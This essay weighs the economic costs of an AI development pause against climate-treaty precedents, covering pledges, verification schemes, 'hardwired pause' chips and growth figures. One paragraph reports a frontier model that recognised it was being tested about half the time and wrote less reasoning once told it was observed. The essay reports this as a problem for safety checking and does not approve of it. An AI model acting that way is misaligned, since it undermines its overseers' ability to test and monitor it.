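Letting countries write their own pledges explains most of this pattern, because a government that expects emissions cuts to be expensive can promise little and still join. More than 180 countries had filed pledges by the end of the Paris conference, including major oil exporters, and many poor countries made part of their pledge conditional on foreign aid. If this explanation is right, membership should jump whenever diplomats adopt such a rule, whatever clean energy costs at the time, as it did in 2009–2010 and again in 2015.

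But the rule does not explain how much a country promises. *The domestic politics of international climate commitments* (Tørstad, Sælen and Bøyum, 2020) tested which national characteristics went with more ambitious Paris pledges. More democratic countries and those more vulnerable to climate change tended to promise more, while countries with larger economies or more income from coal tended to promise less. The coal result suggests that governments weigh what they would give up, including the loss of an existing industry as well as the price of replacing its electricity.

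Comparing participation before and after solar prices fell cannot show what the fall did, because panels became cheaper for nearly every country at about the same time. A better test would follow the same countries through several rounds of pledges and check whether promises grew most where clean power had become cheapest relative to coal and gas. Researchers would also have to make the pledges comparable. The European Union promises to cut its total emissions, while India promises to emit less for each unit of economic output, which still allows its total to grow. Which pledge looks more ambitious depends on how much a researcher thinks a poorer country should do.

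Cleaner air is another reason to cut emissions that does not depend on what other countries do. Coal smoke kills people near the power station, so a country that burns less coal benefits within a few years. In 2013, after severe smog in Beijing, China's government ordered the surrounding region to burn less coal, and national coal use then fell for three years. Solar power was still a negligible part of China's electricity at the time. The effort to reduce smog helps explain why China, which had refused any target in 1997, agreed with the United States in November 2014 that its emissions would peak around 2030. But cleaner air is a limited motive for joining a climate treaty, because a country can clean its air without signing one, and chimney filters remove soot and sulphur without reducing carbon dioxide.

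Cheaper technology probably had its largest effect on the content of later pledges. India pledged in 2015 that non-fossil sources would make up 40% of its generating capacity by 2030. It reached that share in 2021, raised the pledge to 50% in 2022, and reached 50% in 2025. China pledged in 2020 to have at least 1,200 gigawatts of wind and solar capacity by 2030 and passed that mark in 2024. Neither government could have expected such growth at 2010 prices. In both countries, though, construction ran ahead of the pledge, and the government then pledged roughly what it was already going to do.

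### Cutting emissions without a limit

The United States is the clearest case of emissions falling without any obligation to cut them. In 2015 President Obama's administration issued the Clean Power Plan, a regulation that would have cut carbon dioxide emissions from power plants to 32% below their 2005 level by 2030. The administration expected it to cost about $8 billion a year by then. The Supreme Court suspended the rule in February 2016, before any power company had to comply, and President Trump's administration repealed it in 2019. That year power plants emitted about a third less than in 2005, meeting the target eleven years early. In 2020, when the pandemic reduced demand, their emissions were about 40% below the 2005 level.

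Cheaper energy was the main cause of the fall in emissions, but much of it was natural gas rather than wind or solar. Drilling companies had learned to extract gas from shale, and gas plants, which emit about half as much carbon dioxide as coal plants for the same electricity, replaced many old coal plants. Wind and solar farms contributed a smaller share, helped by federal tax credits and state laws that required utilities to buy renewable power. The target was also fairly easy to meet, because emissions had already fallen by about 20% when the administration issued the rule.

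The case shows that the abatement cost of a given target can fall to almost nothing in a few years without making a government willing to accept the target. When Trump announced in June 2017 that he would leave the Paris Agreement, he cited a forecast by the consultants NERA of up to 2.7 million lost jobs by 2025, much like the figure the House committee had heard two decades earlier. By then American power plants were already most of the way to the target that his administration later repealed.

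Globally, the effect of cheaper clean energy on emissions is easier to see than any effect on participation. The Brussels Times' *US leaves Paris climate agreement again, despite being world's 2nd largest emitter* (2026) reports a projection by the research group Climate Action Tracker that current policies would lead to 2.6°C of warming by the end of the century. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, the group had projected about 3.6°C. Cheaper clean power accounts for part of the improvement, and government policies, including the subsidies that helped make it cheap, account for much of the rest. But global emissions have kept rising, and projected warming still exceeds the agreement's goal of well below 2°C.

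### American withdrawals, late pledges and the Antalya conference

The United States left the Paris Agreement on 27 January 2026, becoming the only country to leave it twice. A White House spokeswoman said the agreement had "stifled economic growth", according to Newsmax's *US Formally Leaves Paris Climate Agreement* (2026). That charge is odd, because the agreement let the country choose its own target. Earlier that month, Trump had also begun withdrawing from the 1992 UN climate convention, under which governments negotiated both Kyoto and Paris. AP's *Experts say Trump pullout from UN climate fighting will hurt world* (2026) reports that the Senate had approved the convention unanimously. The withdrawal from the convention takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to OKDIARIO's *EEUU dejará la Convención Climática de la ONU en febrero de 2027*. An 18-member House delegation attended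 this year's climate conference to call for renewed cooperation, but the visit did not change the country's status, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026).

Solar equipment cost less than a third as much in 2026 as it had when Obama joined the Paris Agreement, so the American exits contradict a simple rule that lower costs keep countries in. They do not show that cost is irrelevant, because the United States gains less from cheap panels than most countries and loses more if the world gives up fossil fuels. It is the world's largest producer of oil and gas, and it pays far more than China to build solar farms. The Trump administration has also threatened tariffs against countries that support a carbon tax on shipping, which suggests it wants more than to escape its own obligations.

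No other country has followed the United States out of the Paris Agreement. Argentina has stayed, although its president, Javier Milei, shares many of Trump's views. Cheap clean energy may be one reason, and leaders quoted by AP say Americans will miss out on a growing green economy. But staying requires almost nothing of governments, which set their own targets and face no penalty for missing them, so continued membership fits either explanation equally well.

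The pledges for 2035 are more informative because governments chose them when solar and wind power had never been cheaper. Only about a dozen of the 195 members met the February 2025 deadline, and 64 had filed by the end of September. That month China promised to cut its emissions by 7–10% from their peak by 2035, though many analysts thought it could manage about 30%. China has some of the world's cheapest clean power, so high costs cannot explain such a cautious target. Its record suggests that its leaders prefer promises they are sure to exceed. If so, its pledges understate what cheap technology will do to its emissions, and what it builds is a better guide. In the last weeks of Joe Biden's presidency, the United States promised to cut its emissions to 61–66% below their 2005 level by 2035, but it dropped the promise when it left the agreement.

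In November 2026 governments met in Antalya, Turkey, for the thirty-first annual conference under the convention, but failed to agree on a joint declaration, the "Antalya pact". According to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026), the EU, Britain and several countries especially vulnerable to climate change rejected it in the final hours. The main dispute was whether to repeat the promise, made in Dubai in 2023, to move away from fossil fuels. The Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026) reports that the last draft omitted any mention of fossil fuels but included carbon capture, which opponents feared would become an excuse to keep producing fossil fuels.

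Participants disagree about who was to blame. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU for threatening to walk out, and say that many developing countries would have accepted the text despite its weakness on finance. They write for Third World Network, a campaign group that often criticises rich countries. A separate text on cutting emissions also failed. An Indian think tank quoted in Down To Earth's *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (2026) says the objections to that text came from Saudi Arabia and Russia, which both depend heavily on oil and gas exports. Cheap solar panels do not lower the cost of a climate agreement for fossil-fuel exporters, because the panels threaten their income and a treaty that sped up the shift to clean energy would threaten it more.

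Governments at the conference also disagreed about money. They left unresolved a proposed target of $120 billion for helping poor countries adapt to a warmer climate, and they pledged about $50 million to the UN's Adaptation Fund, which is seeking at least $1.2 billion by 2029. Sea walls and drought-resistant crops have not become cheaper the way solar panels have, so falling energy costs do little to settle this disagreement.

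Governments agreed more easily on expanding clean energy. Around 80 countries signed a voluntary pledge that electricity should meet 35% of the world's final energy demand by 2035, and the conference adopted 46 narrower decisions, according to Daily Sabah's *COP31 adopts 46 climate decisions as Türkiye secures $26B*. Many governments will promise to build more of something that has become cheap, but they are much less willing to promise to give up coal, oil and gas. Only the second promise is a limit of the kind Kyoto imposed.

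### The Montreal Protocol and its substitutes

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 protects the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. It restricts chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers then used in refrigerators, spray cans, foam and the cleaning of electronics. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed it at first. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified it, and production of the chemicals it covers has fallen by about 99%. It is the obvious case for examining whether cheap substitutes made a strict treaty possible.

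The substitutes came largely after the treaty. DuPont, the largest manufacturer of CFCs, had dropped most of its research on alternatives around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely. In 1986 the company said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if there was a market for them. The next year governments agreed to halve CFC use by 1998, which created that market. In 1988 DuPont promised to stop making CFCs. Substitutes then turned out to be easier to develop and cheaper than most companies had predicted, and some electronics firms saved money by redesigning their processes so that circuit boards needed no cleaning. Governments responded by tightening the treaty, agreeing in 1990 to end CFC production by 2000 and in 1992 to bring the date for industrial countries forward to 1996.

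Under the Montreal Protocol, falling costs made governments accept stricter limits, and the first limits had helped to bring those costs down. Germany's solar subsidies worked in a similar way, but the government commitments were of a different kind. Companies knew from a Montreal limit exactly when their old product would become illegal, whereas under the Paris Agreement they learn only what a government hopes to achieve.

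Cheaper substitutes do not account for the spread of membership to poor countries. China and India stayed out at first because they expected to need CFCs for refrigerators that their people were just beginning to afford. In 1990 the members created a fund, paid for by rich countries, to cover the extra cost of switching, and China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Developing countries also had ten more years to comply. Members could not trade CFCs with countries outside the treaty, so staying out meant losing suppliers and customers. Because the fund, the extra time and the trade restrictions all encouraged countries to join, nobody can say how many would have joined because of cheaper substitutes alone.

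The Montreal Protocol was also more likely to succeed from the start. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the benefits to Americans, mainly fewer deaths from skin cancer, were worth more than a hundred times the cost, and that cutting CFCs would leave the United States better off even if no other country did so. Nordhaus and Boyer estimated that Kyoto would return one dollar in benefits for every seven spent. Few companies made CFCs, which were a minor part of DuPont's sales, whereas fossil fuels supplied most of the energy in every large economy.

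A later amendment brought the same treaty into climate policy. Manufacturers had replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which do not deplete the ozone layer but trap far more heat than carbon dioxide. In Kigali in 2016, the members agreed to reduce them on binding schedules that apply to China and India as well as rich countries. American companies had already developed the next generation of refrigerants and lobbied for the amendment because it would enlarge the market for these products. In 2022 the Senate, which had never voted on Kyoto, approved the amendment by 69 votes to 27.

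## What an AI pause would give up

The American companies that lobbied for the Kigali Amendment already had replacements for the refrigerants it restricted. AI companies have nothing that could fully replace frontier training, so during a pause the world would go without any benefits new models would have brought. That loss would be less than the whole value of AI, because people would keep using existing models and would probably find more uses for them every year.

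### The price of a year's delay

Suppose AI is worth V a year to the economy when a pause begins. Without the pause, that yearly rate would grow by a factor G over the next twelve months. With it, the rate grows by a smaller factor D, because existing models keep spreading to more firms and households. If growth is steady, the economy gains V × (G − 1)/ln G over the year without a pause and V × (D − 1)/ln D with one, where ln is the natural logarithm. The pause cost for the year is the difference:

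pause cost = V × [(G − 1)/ln G − (D − 1)/ln D]

The values V = $100 billion, G = 3 and D = 2 are round numbers for illustration, not estimates. Without a pause, AI produces about $182 billion of value over the year, as its yearly rate climbs from $100 billion to $300 billion. With a pause, it produces about $144 billion. The pause therefore costs about $38 billion, roughly a fifth of the value AI would have produced that year. Halting inference as well would cost the whole $182 billion.

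The estimated cost depends heavily on how fast existing models spread, rising to $59 billion if D is 1.5 and falling to $18 billion if D is 2.5. It could even be negative for a while. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company more than doubles the computing power it gives customers by taking it from research, and if customers had been waiting for capacity, that shift alone would speed up growth. V also has to measure value rather than sales, because someone who pays $20 a month for a service worth $100 to her gains $80 that no company reports. The formula leaves out an offsetting saving, the money companies would have spent on training.

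The loss continues after the pause ends. In the example, AI is then producing value at a rate of $200 billion a year, instead of the $300 billion it would have reached without the pause. If growth resumes at threefold a year, the second year costs another $182 billion, nearly five times the loss during the pause. If companies catch up completely by the end of the second year, that year's loss is about $81 billion. Some catching up is likely. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a 2026 paper that models when an AI developer should pause, assumes that computing power keeps growing while the developer waits, which lets it move faster afterwards. But the paper also cites a warning from the AI Futures Project that computing power left unused under an agreement could cause very rapid progress once the agreement ended. A quick recovery would reduce the cost of the pause but might also undo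 some of its safety benefit.

Critics of a pause often argue that it would delay medical advances. The hosts of ChinaTalk's podcast *ModelTalk*, for example, discussed the cancer cures that could be lost to an eighteen-month delay. About 600,000 Americans die of cancer each year. If a paused model would have led to a treatment that saved 1% of them, an eighteen-month delay would result in 9,000 more deaths. American regulators generally value a life at $10 million in safety rules, so this loss would come to $90 billion, more than twice the $38 billion above. The calculation assumes that the lack of better AI is what delays the treatment. But clinical trials take years regardless of which model proposed the drug, and a smaller system built for drug research might have found it too.

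### Idle chips, growth and share prices

The four largest spenders on data centres, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, may invest more than $1 trillion in 2027, according to NDTV, and have almost $2.4 trillion in commitments for leases, energy and other expenses, most of it for AI. Only part of this would count as a pause cost. Money already spent is gone with or without a pause, so the cost is the value lost when the equipment moves to its next best use. If a $10 billion data centre would have produced $3 billion of value a year in training and produces $2 billion serving customers, the pause costs $1 billion a year. It costs $3 billion only if the chips sit idle.

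Data centres need not sit idle. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a temporary pause during which companies must use all their computing power for inference. The extra capacity would push down the price of using AI, so data-centre owners would earn less than they had planned, but customers would gain much of what the owners lost. Companies would probably still cancel some new buildings, which would free workers and materials for other projects. AI construction has been delaying some of these projects. Ramzanali (2026), in *After the AI Crash*, notes that it has made electricians harder to hire.

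Cancellations would show up quickly in American growth figures. Ramzanali cites a calculation that AI-related investment accounted for over 90% of growth in the first half of 2025, while Bloomberg estimates that it accounted for half of the past year's 2% growth. The estimates cover different periods and may use different definitions of AI investment. Either could be too high if it counts imported equipment, which isn't part of American output. If a company spends $100 billion on servers, including $60 billion on imports, American output rises by only $40 billion.

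Growth measures the change in output, so if AI investment stayed at this year's level instead of rising, it would add nothing to growth. By Bloomberg's figure, the economy would then grow by about 1% instead of 2%. If investment shrank, it would subtract from growth.

Share prices are even more exposed to a pause. NDTV reports that the companies in the S&P 500, the main index of large American firms, have gained nearly $33 trillion in value since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Nearly three quarters of the index's rise came from 20 companies, most of them tied to AI, and about 16% came from the chipmaker Nvidia. According to Ramzanali, the seven largest technology companies make up 35% of the whole market, but AI accounts for only part of their value, since they also sell phones, advertising and office software.

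Some investors were already nervous before Amodei's September essay. On 29 August, two weeks before it, Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, wrote that the technology-heavy Nasdaq 100 index could fall by as much as 50% if AI spending did not pay off. Ramzanali warns that a bust on the scale of the dot-com crash could wipe out more than $20 trillion of household wealth. Both describe investors losing faith in AI's profits. A pause might cause that, but so might higher interest rates, which NDTV suggests are the larger danger. If a crash is coming anyway, the cost of a pause includes only the additional losses it causes.

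The limited evidence since September suggests that talk of slowing down does not by itself drive investors away. Such talk did help stall a recovery in chipmakers' shares, according to NDTV. But on 19 November, two months after Amodei called for a slower pace, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic wanted to slow down but had not agreed to stop, so the sale does not show how investors would react to a pause.

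Adding the fall in share prices to the delayed benefits would count much of the same loss twice, because shares fall when investors expect less profit from the delayed models. A crash does separate damage to the rest of the economy when banks lend less, firms outside the technology industry close, and people lose their jobs, as nearly 9 million Americans did in the crisis that began in 2008. Governments could reduce this damage, as the EIA found they could reduce the disruption it expected from Kyoto. Ramzanali wants Congress to prepare for a crash by planning more generous unemployment insurance and a public cloud computing service that would run on abandoned data centres. Both would also help after a pause that let inference continue.

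### Enforcement and lost position

Distrust of the monitors could add much more to the cost of a pause than inspectors and monitoring equipment would. *The Closing Window*, a 2026 paper on how governments might lose the ability to restrain AI, describes two ways to enforce limits on training. Ideally, monitors could tell training from inference without prying into everything else a company does. If states did not trust the monitors, they might switch off their chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm it. The paper points out that this would also eliminate the economic benefits of inference. In the illustrative example, if all of AI's value depended on those chips, the yearly cost would rise from $38 billion to $182 billion. Distrust could therefore account for more of the cost of a pause than the loss of the models it prevented.

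AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes a way to verify a slowdown without new hardware. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the AI companies and read their internal messages and work logs. The chips could keep running, but the companies would have to reveal commercial secrets, and perhaps military ones, to a rival government. That loss is hard to value in money, and officials who handle secrets may care more about it than about the financial cost.

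Politicians usually worry most about losing ground to a rival. US officials and technology executives have repeatedly argued that any slowdown would hand China a decisive strategic advantage, according to The New Indian Express' *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development*. This argument is strong against a long pause by the United States alone but much weaker against a pause by both countries because, as *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) explains, neither would then fall behind a rival that is still advancing. In a joint pause, the leader still loses the chance to extend its lead, and each country risks the other cheating. That risk grows as the pause goes on, because accumulating computing power could let a secret programme reach the paused frontier sooner.

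Companies face a similar fear, but their losses differ from the country's. Rodriguez (2026) observes in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that every week a company holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers. If Anthropic paused and its customers moved to OpenAI, Anthropic would lose a lot, but the United States would lose relatively little. A company could limit its loss by promising to resume if nobody followed. Irving (2026) defends this kind of pause in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, with the company moving its staff to safety work and products instead of dismissing them.

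### What could stand in for frontier training

Clean electricity does the same job as electricity from fossil fuels, so a country that switches gives up only the difference in price. During an AI pause, nobody can buy the abilities of the unbuilt models from another supplier at a slightly higher price. Wind turbines supply electricity without the carbon dioxide, but a system that could do everything a more capable model does could also do the same harm, which would defeat the purpose of the pause. A pause can therefore rely only on partial substitutes.

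Existing models are the most obvious substitute for newer ones. Rodriguez thinks they could still transform science, medicine and the economy even if companies built nothing more powerful, and a columnist in Semafor's *View* expects them to support years of innovation and growth, provided companies build more data centres to run them. Neither gives a figure, but both imply that D would stay high. The main evidence against this view is that customers move to better models when those appear. This shows that customers prefer the newer model, but it is weaker evidence of how much they would lose without it, especially if it costs about the same. The loss would be small for a firm that uses AI to draft letters and large for one whose product depends on an ability that today's models lack.

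Specialised systems could fill some of the gaps. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, on the equivalent of 100–200 graphics chips for a few weeks. OpenAI probably used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra, its current flagship. A treaty could permit runs of AlphaFold's size without permitting a new Astra, and *The Closing Window* favours exemptions for small runs and for narrow, safe subjects. But somebody would have to decide which subjects are safe, and a small system that designs medicines may also help someone design a poison. Specialised systems also do little for customers who want one assistant for many kinds of work.

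Cheaper safety methods are the closest equivalent in AI to cheap solar panels in climate policy. If developers could show at low cost that a more capable model was safe, governments could let them build it and would need only to slow development, not halt it. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes a version of this in which governments set thresholds for dangerous automation of AI research. A company that crossed one would have an incentive to shift resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading existing AI faster. Fist, Khan and colleagues, who wrote the paper, are not certain this would do more good than harm, partly because they think governments might regulate badly.

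There is little sign so far that such methods are getting cheaper the way solar panels did. Rodriguez reports that Astra recognised that it was being tested about half the time, so good behaviour in a test is less reassuring. When testers told it that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less. Testing a model's behaviour and reading its reasoning are the two main ways of checking it, and both have become less reliable as models have improved. Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers off expanding its models' abilities and onto work such as safety and monitoring, and is moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News. That increases the effort, but nobody has the cost records needed to draw an experience curve for safety. Without one, a government cannot plan on replacing a halt with slower development by any particular date.

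### The hardwired pause

In October 2026 the Working Group on AI Pause Feasibility, in which the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday of Berkeley lead more than two dozen researchers, proposed a way to keep existing models available through a decade-long pause. Under their "hardwired pause", factories would switch from making chips that can train frontier models to making inference-only chips, and governments would gradually retire most of the older chips. Holliday explains in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that the new chips would restrict certain operations that training requires. In the strictest design, the manufacturer would build an approved model into the circuits, so the chip could run nothing else.

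Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren’t really about data centers*, also wants a pause to target chips. Targeting chips would give up less than targeting data centres, because a ban on new data centres would also hold back existing models.

The working group's claim is narrower than its press coverage suggests. According to the summary quoted in Weinberg's *Is a "Hardwired Pause" of AI Possible?* (2026), the researchers asked whether a long pause is feasible if world leaders would prefer one, provided they were confident that others were pausing too or that they would catch cheats in time. The researchers do not claim that leaders have this preference. Weinberg, a philosopher who had doubted that a pause could overcome this collective action problem, has some reason to remain doubtful, because the researchers assume this willingness to pause. Holliday himself says that political willingness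 may be the hardest part.

Good evidence supports their claim about supply. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it depends on mirrors from one German firm. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a separate study of ways to enforce AI agreements, adds that three firms make all the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need and that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors. It concludes that nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today. According to Fithian, China has come closest to a complete supply chain of its own but still needs foreign components. All the governments that control these suppliers would have to cooperate, including some that earn a great deal from them.

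The claim about inference-only chips also has some independent support. A model needs a lot of memory and little arithmetic to produce text. Yuan and Long (2026), in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips*, found that the arithmetic units of ordinary AI chips run at less than 10% of their capacity during this work. A chip with less arithmetic and more memory could therefore be cheaper to use for producing text and worse at training. But they studied the economics of chip design and did not test whether a determined government could link many such chips together and train on them anyway.

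The case is weakest on how long the pause could last. In *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, which Mint published in English, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday say that it could last a decade or more, depending on how fast training becomes more efficient. If the number of chips needed to match Astra starts at 100,000 and halves every year, it falls to about 3,100 after five years and to fewer than 100 after ten, which a company could hide in an ordinary office building. A cheat would have to surpass the paused frontier, not just match it, and researchers with fewer training chips would probably find fewer improvements. Even so, the ten-year estimate depends on a rate of progress that nobody can predict. *How to Catch a GPU* is a little more hopeful. It judges that chips become easier to divert as a cheat needs fewer of them, but that tracking does not fail altogether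 at any particular size.

The first years might be the hardest. Until factories have made enough inference-only chips, the old ones would have to run existing models under supervision, and Fithian concedes that the tools for verifying this are unfinished. Governments would also need a nearly complete count of the chips already in use. If the verification or the count failed, states might fall back on switching chips off, and the proposal would lose its main economic advantage.

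Even if everything worked, a hardwired pause would have substantial drawbacks. Nvidia would have to stop making its most profitable products, and owners of training chips would lose whatever value the chips still had when they were retired. Eichengreen and his co-authors concede that the companies whose models won approval could become privileged monopolists unless regulators restrained them. Customers could not easily adapt a model built into a chip, and if they found a dangerous flaw, the supplier could add outside filters but could not retrain the model. The researchers would allow "scientific preserves", where governments jointly supervise training chips for declared research, so some specialised systems would still be developed.

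The cost of a pause also depends on its length. In the illustrative example, a two-year pause costs about $295 billion by the end of the second year, compared with $119 billion for a one-year pause that companies fully make up for in the second year. The example can't be extended to ten years, because AI's value cannot triple every year for a decade, but a long pause still costs more per year than a short one if better models would have kept adding value.

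### How much safety would justify the cost

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has estimated how much the United States should spend to reduce the risk that AI kills everyone. He starts from the $10 million value that regulators place on one life. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual US output per person, which is about $86,000, as Gilson (2026) explains in an article for Stanford's business school. If ten years of spending would remove half of a 1% risk, the reduction would be worth $50,000 per person, or $5,000 a year, about 6% of output.

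Nobody knows how large the risk is or how much spending would reduce it, so Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values. The best level of spending averaged slightly more than 8% of GDP, and he concludes that at least 1%, or more than $310 billion a year, is justified. *Future-proofing*, a New York Times article reprinted by DT Next, says this holds in almost every scenario he examined. "Most scenarios" is a safer description, because Gilson reports that the best amount was zero in about a third of the simulations, where the risk was negligible or spending could not reduce it. The Times article cites a far lower estimate of actual spending, a little over $100 million worldwide in 2024.

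Jones's method gives a way to estimate how much a pause would have to reduce the risk of death to be worth its cost, although he did not estimate the value of a pause and his figures are for spending on safety, not lost output. If a one-year pause cost the United States 1% of its output, it would cost each of the country's roughly 340 million people about $900. If a life is valued at $10 million, the pause would need to lower each person's risk of dying by about 1 in 11,000 to be worth it. The $38 billion pause from the earlier example would need to lower it by only about 1 in 90,000. A pause that cost about 4% of GDP, the loss Jones attributes to the measures against Covid, would need to lower it by about 1 in 2,700.

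All of these losses are small next to the risks that worry people who want a pause. If AI carries a 1% risk of killing everyone and a pause removes a tenth of it, each person's risk falls by 1 in 1,000, which is enough to justify even the slump. Delaying the cancer treatment changes this little, since 9,000 deaths among 340 million people is a risk of about 1 in 38,000. Jones's figures count only people alive today and would be higher if they included later generations.

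So the cost would decide whether a pause is worthwhile only if the pause removed very little risk, which is quite possible. Researchers might learn little during the pause, companies might race to catch up afterwards, or another country might continue in secret and build the dangerous model first. In the last case, the pause could even raise the risk, and then it would not be worthwhile even if it cost nothing. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 1 in 100,000, or who thinks a pause would only postpone it, can accept Jones's method and still oppose a pause.

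## Whether a pause costs more the later it starts

Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, the year of the first well-known call for an AI pause. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, it was about $17 billion. A pause today would interrupt a much larger industry than a pause in 2023 would have.

### The argument from growth

In a 2023 discussion of when to pause, one participant suggested weighing the growth that each day of a pause would delay against the risk of catastrophe it would avoid. The participant expected both to increase as models improved and did not know which would increase faster, but thought the cost might rise sharply. One more increase in computing power, perhaps fivefold, might automate another 1–7% of a country's economy.

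In the United States, 1% of output is about $315 billion a year. If AI did the work behind that 1% at half the cost, and the people who had done it found equally productive jobs, the country would save about $158 billion a year, so each month of delay would cost $13 billion. At 7% of output, each month of delay would cost $92 billion. The 1–7% range was a guess, however, and these figures hold only if firms would put a new model to work as soon as it appeared.

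Supporters of a pause often say they favour technology and growth and want a single exception for AI. Some critics reply that the exception would keep growing, because AI that can replace human labour would eventually produce most economic growth. They compare pausing AI today with pausing electricity in 1880. Electricity was one technology among many, but most of the others came to depend on it.

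The comparison with electricity is weaker against a pause that leaves existing models in use. Such a pause is more like banning better generators while letting people wire as many houses as they like. That ban would still have been very costly in 1880, when generators were poor and Edison had not yet opened New York's first central power station, which he did in 1882. Fifty years later it would have cost much less. So the comparison works only if today's models are as far from their potential as the generators of 1880 were, which opponents of a pause would have to show separately.

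### Revenue, investment and use

Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026, when it applied to sell shares to the public. The table's revenue figures come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge* and, for the third quarter of 2026, from The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The investment figures come from *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) and cover Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which pay for most AI data centres.

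| Year | Anthropic's revenue | Five firms' spending on buildings and equipment |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | – | $155 billion |
| 2023 | $41 million | $150 billion |
| 2024 | $386 million | $226 billion |
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | $381 billion |
| 2026 | about $33 billion in nine months (unaudited) | $755 billion (forecast) |
| 2027 | – | $1,090 billion (researchers' estimate) |

American rules require an independent auditor to check the annual accounts in such a filing, but not the half-year or quarterly ones. Every revenue figure for OpenAI is also unaudited, and most come from leaks. An unnamed person told Bloomberg that OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier. The two companies' combined revenue that quarter was about $27 billion, or $108 billion at a yearly rate. That is close to the V of $100 billion in the earlier example, although the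 companies count revenue differently and V should include value that customers do not pay for.

Growth has recently slowed. Anthropic's revenue rose by about 47% in the third quarter, after rising by more than 140% in the second. Even 47% a quarter would multiply revenue by more than four and a half in a year. OpenAI's annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over twelve months, was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Blake (2026) reported in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* that an earlier figure of about $70 billion had already come down to $50 billion, partly because of a change in accounting treatment. Because accounting changes can affect annualised revenue this way, it is a poor basis for forecasting the cost of a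 pause.

The four largest spenders put more than $210 billion into buildings and equipment in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Not all of it is for AI, since Amazon also builds warehouses. Their spending plans for the whole year have hardly changed since July and now total $720–740 billion.

Far fewer firms have taken up AI than the revenue figures might suggest. The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks. Until November 2025 it asked whether they used AI to produce goods or services, and the share that did had risen by 3.9 percentage points in a year (Federal Reserve, 2026), to a little under 10%. The bureau now asks about AI in any business function, so the two series can't be joined. On this broader question, the share rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% by early October 2026 (Kent Applied, *Healthcare's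 AI use, every two weeks*). The bureau's own *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives 17–20% for the months up to early May, so most of that rise came later.

AI use is much more common among large firms, at 40.7% of those with at least 250 employees (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025 and that these firms employed 32% of workers. But the number of firms using AI rose by about 40% in a year when Anthropic's revenue grew many times over. Most of the extra revenue must have come from customers who spent more or switched from other suppliers, rather than from firms trying AI for the first time.

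Surveys have found only small effects on business results so far. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. The survey came out in February, before most of this year's revenue growth, and did not cover profit.

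Small firms sound more positive. In PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring*, 44% said the financial effect of AI had been good, 7.5% said it had been bad, and 27% had seen none. Firms that often used AI were also more likely to be growing, but growing firms may have more money to try new tools. Goldman Sachs found that 86% of the firms that had been through its small-business programme used AI, but only 15% had built it fully into their main operations, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). All these answers are owners' and managers' impressions, which nobody has checked against the firms' accounts.

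### Why these figures miss the next model

Revenue shows what customers pay for existing models, but the cost of a pause depends on what the next model would add. A company can earn a lot from a new model that adds little. If the model brings in $10 billion a year, but $8 billion of that comes from customers who would have paid the same for the old one, it has raised sales by only $2 billion. The customers who switched may also get more value from the new model than from the old one, but revenue does not include that gain.

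Price changes can also move revenue and value in opposite directions. If OpenAI halves a price and customers use 50% more, its revenue falls by a quarter while customers are better off. This year it has released new models, cut prices and sold more software agents for office work at about the same time, so its revenue figures cannot show how much of the growth came from the new models.

Investment is even harder to interpret. Much of the $755 billion would still be useful for inference during a pause. The figure also measures what companies spend, not what AI produces. Wachter and Wachter point out that companies may be caught up in a bubble, or may each be investing as though they will win most of the market. If five firms each build enough to serve half the customers, together they build two and a half times the capacity needed.

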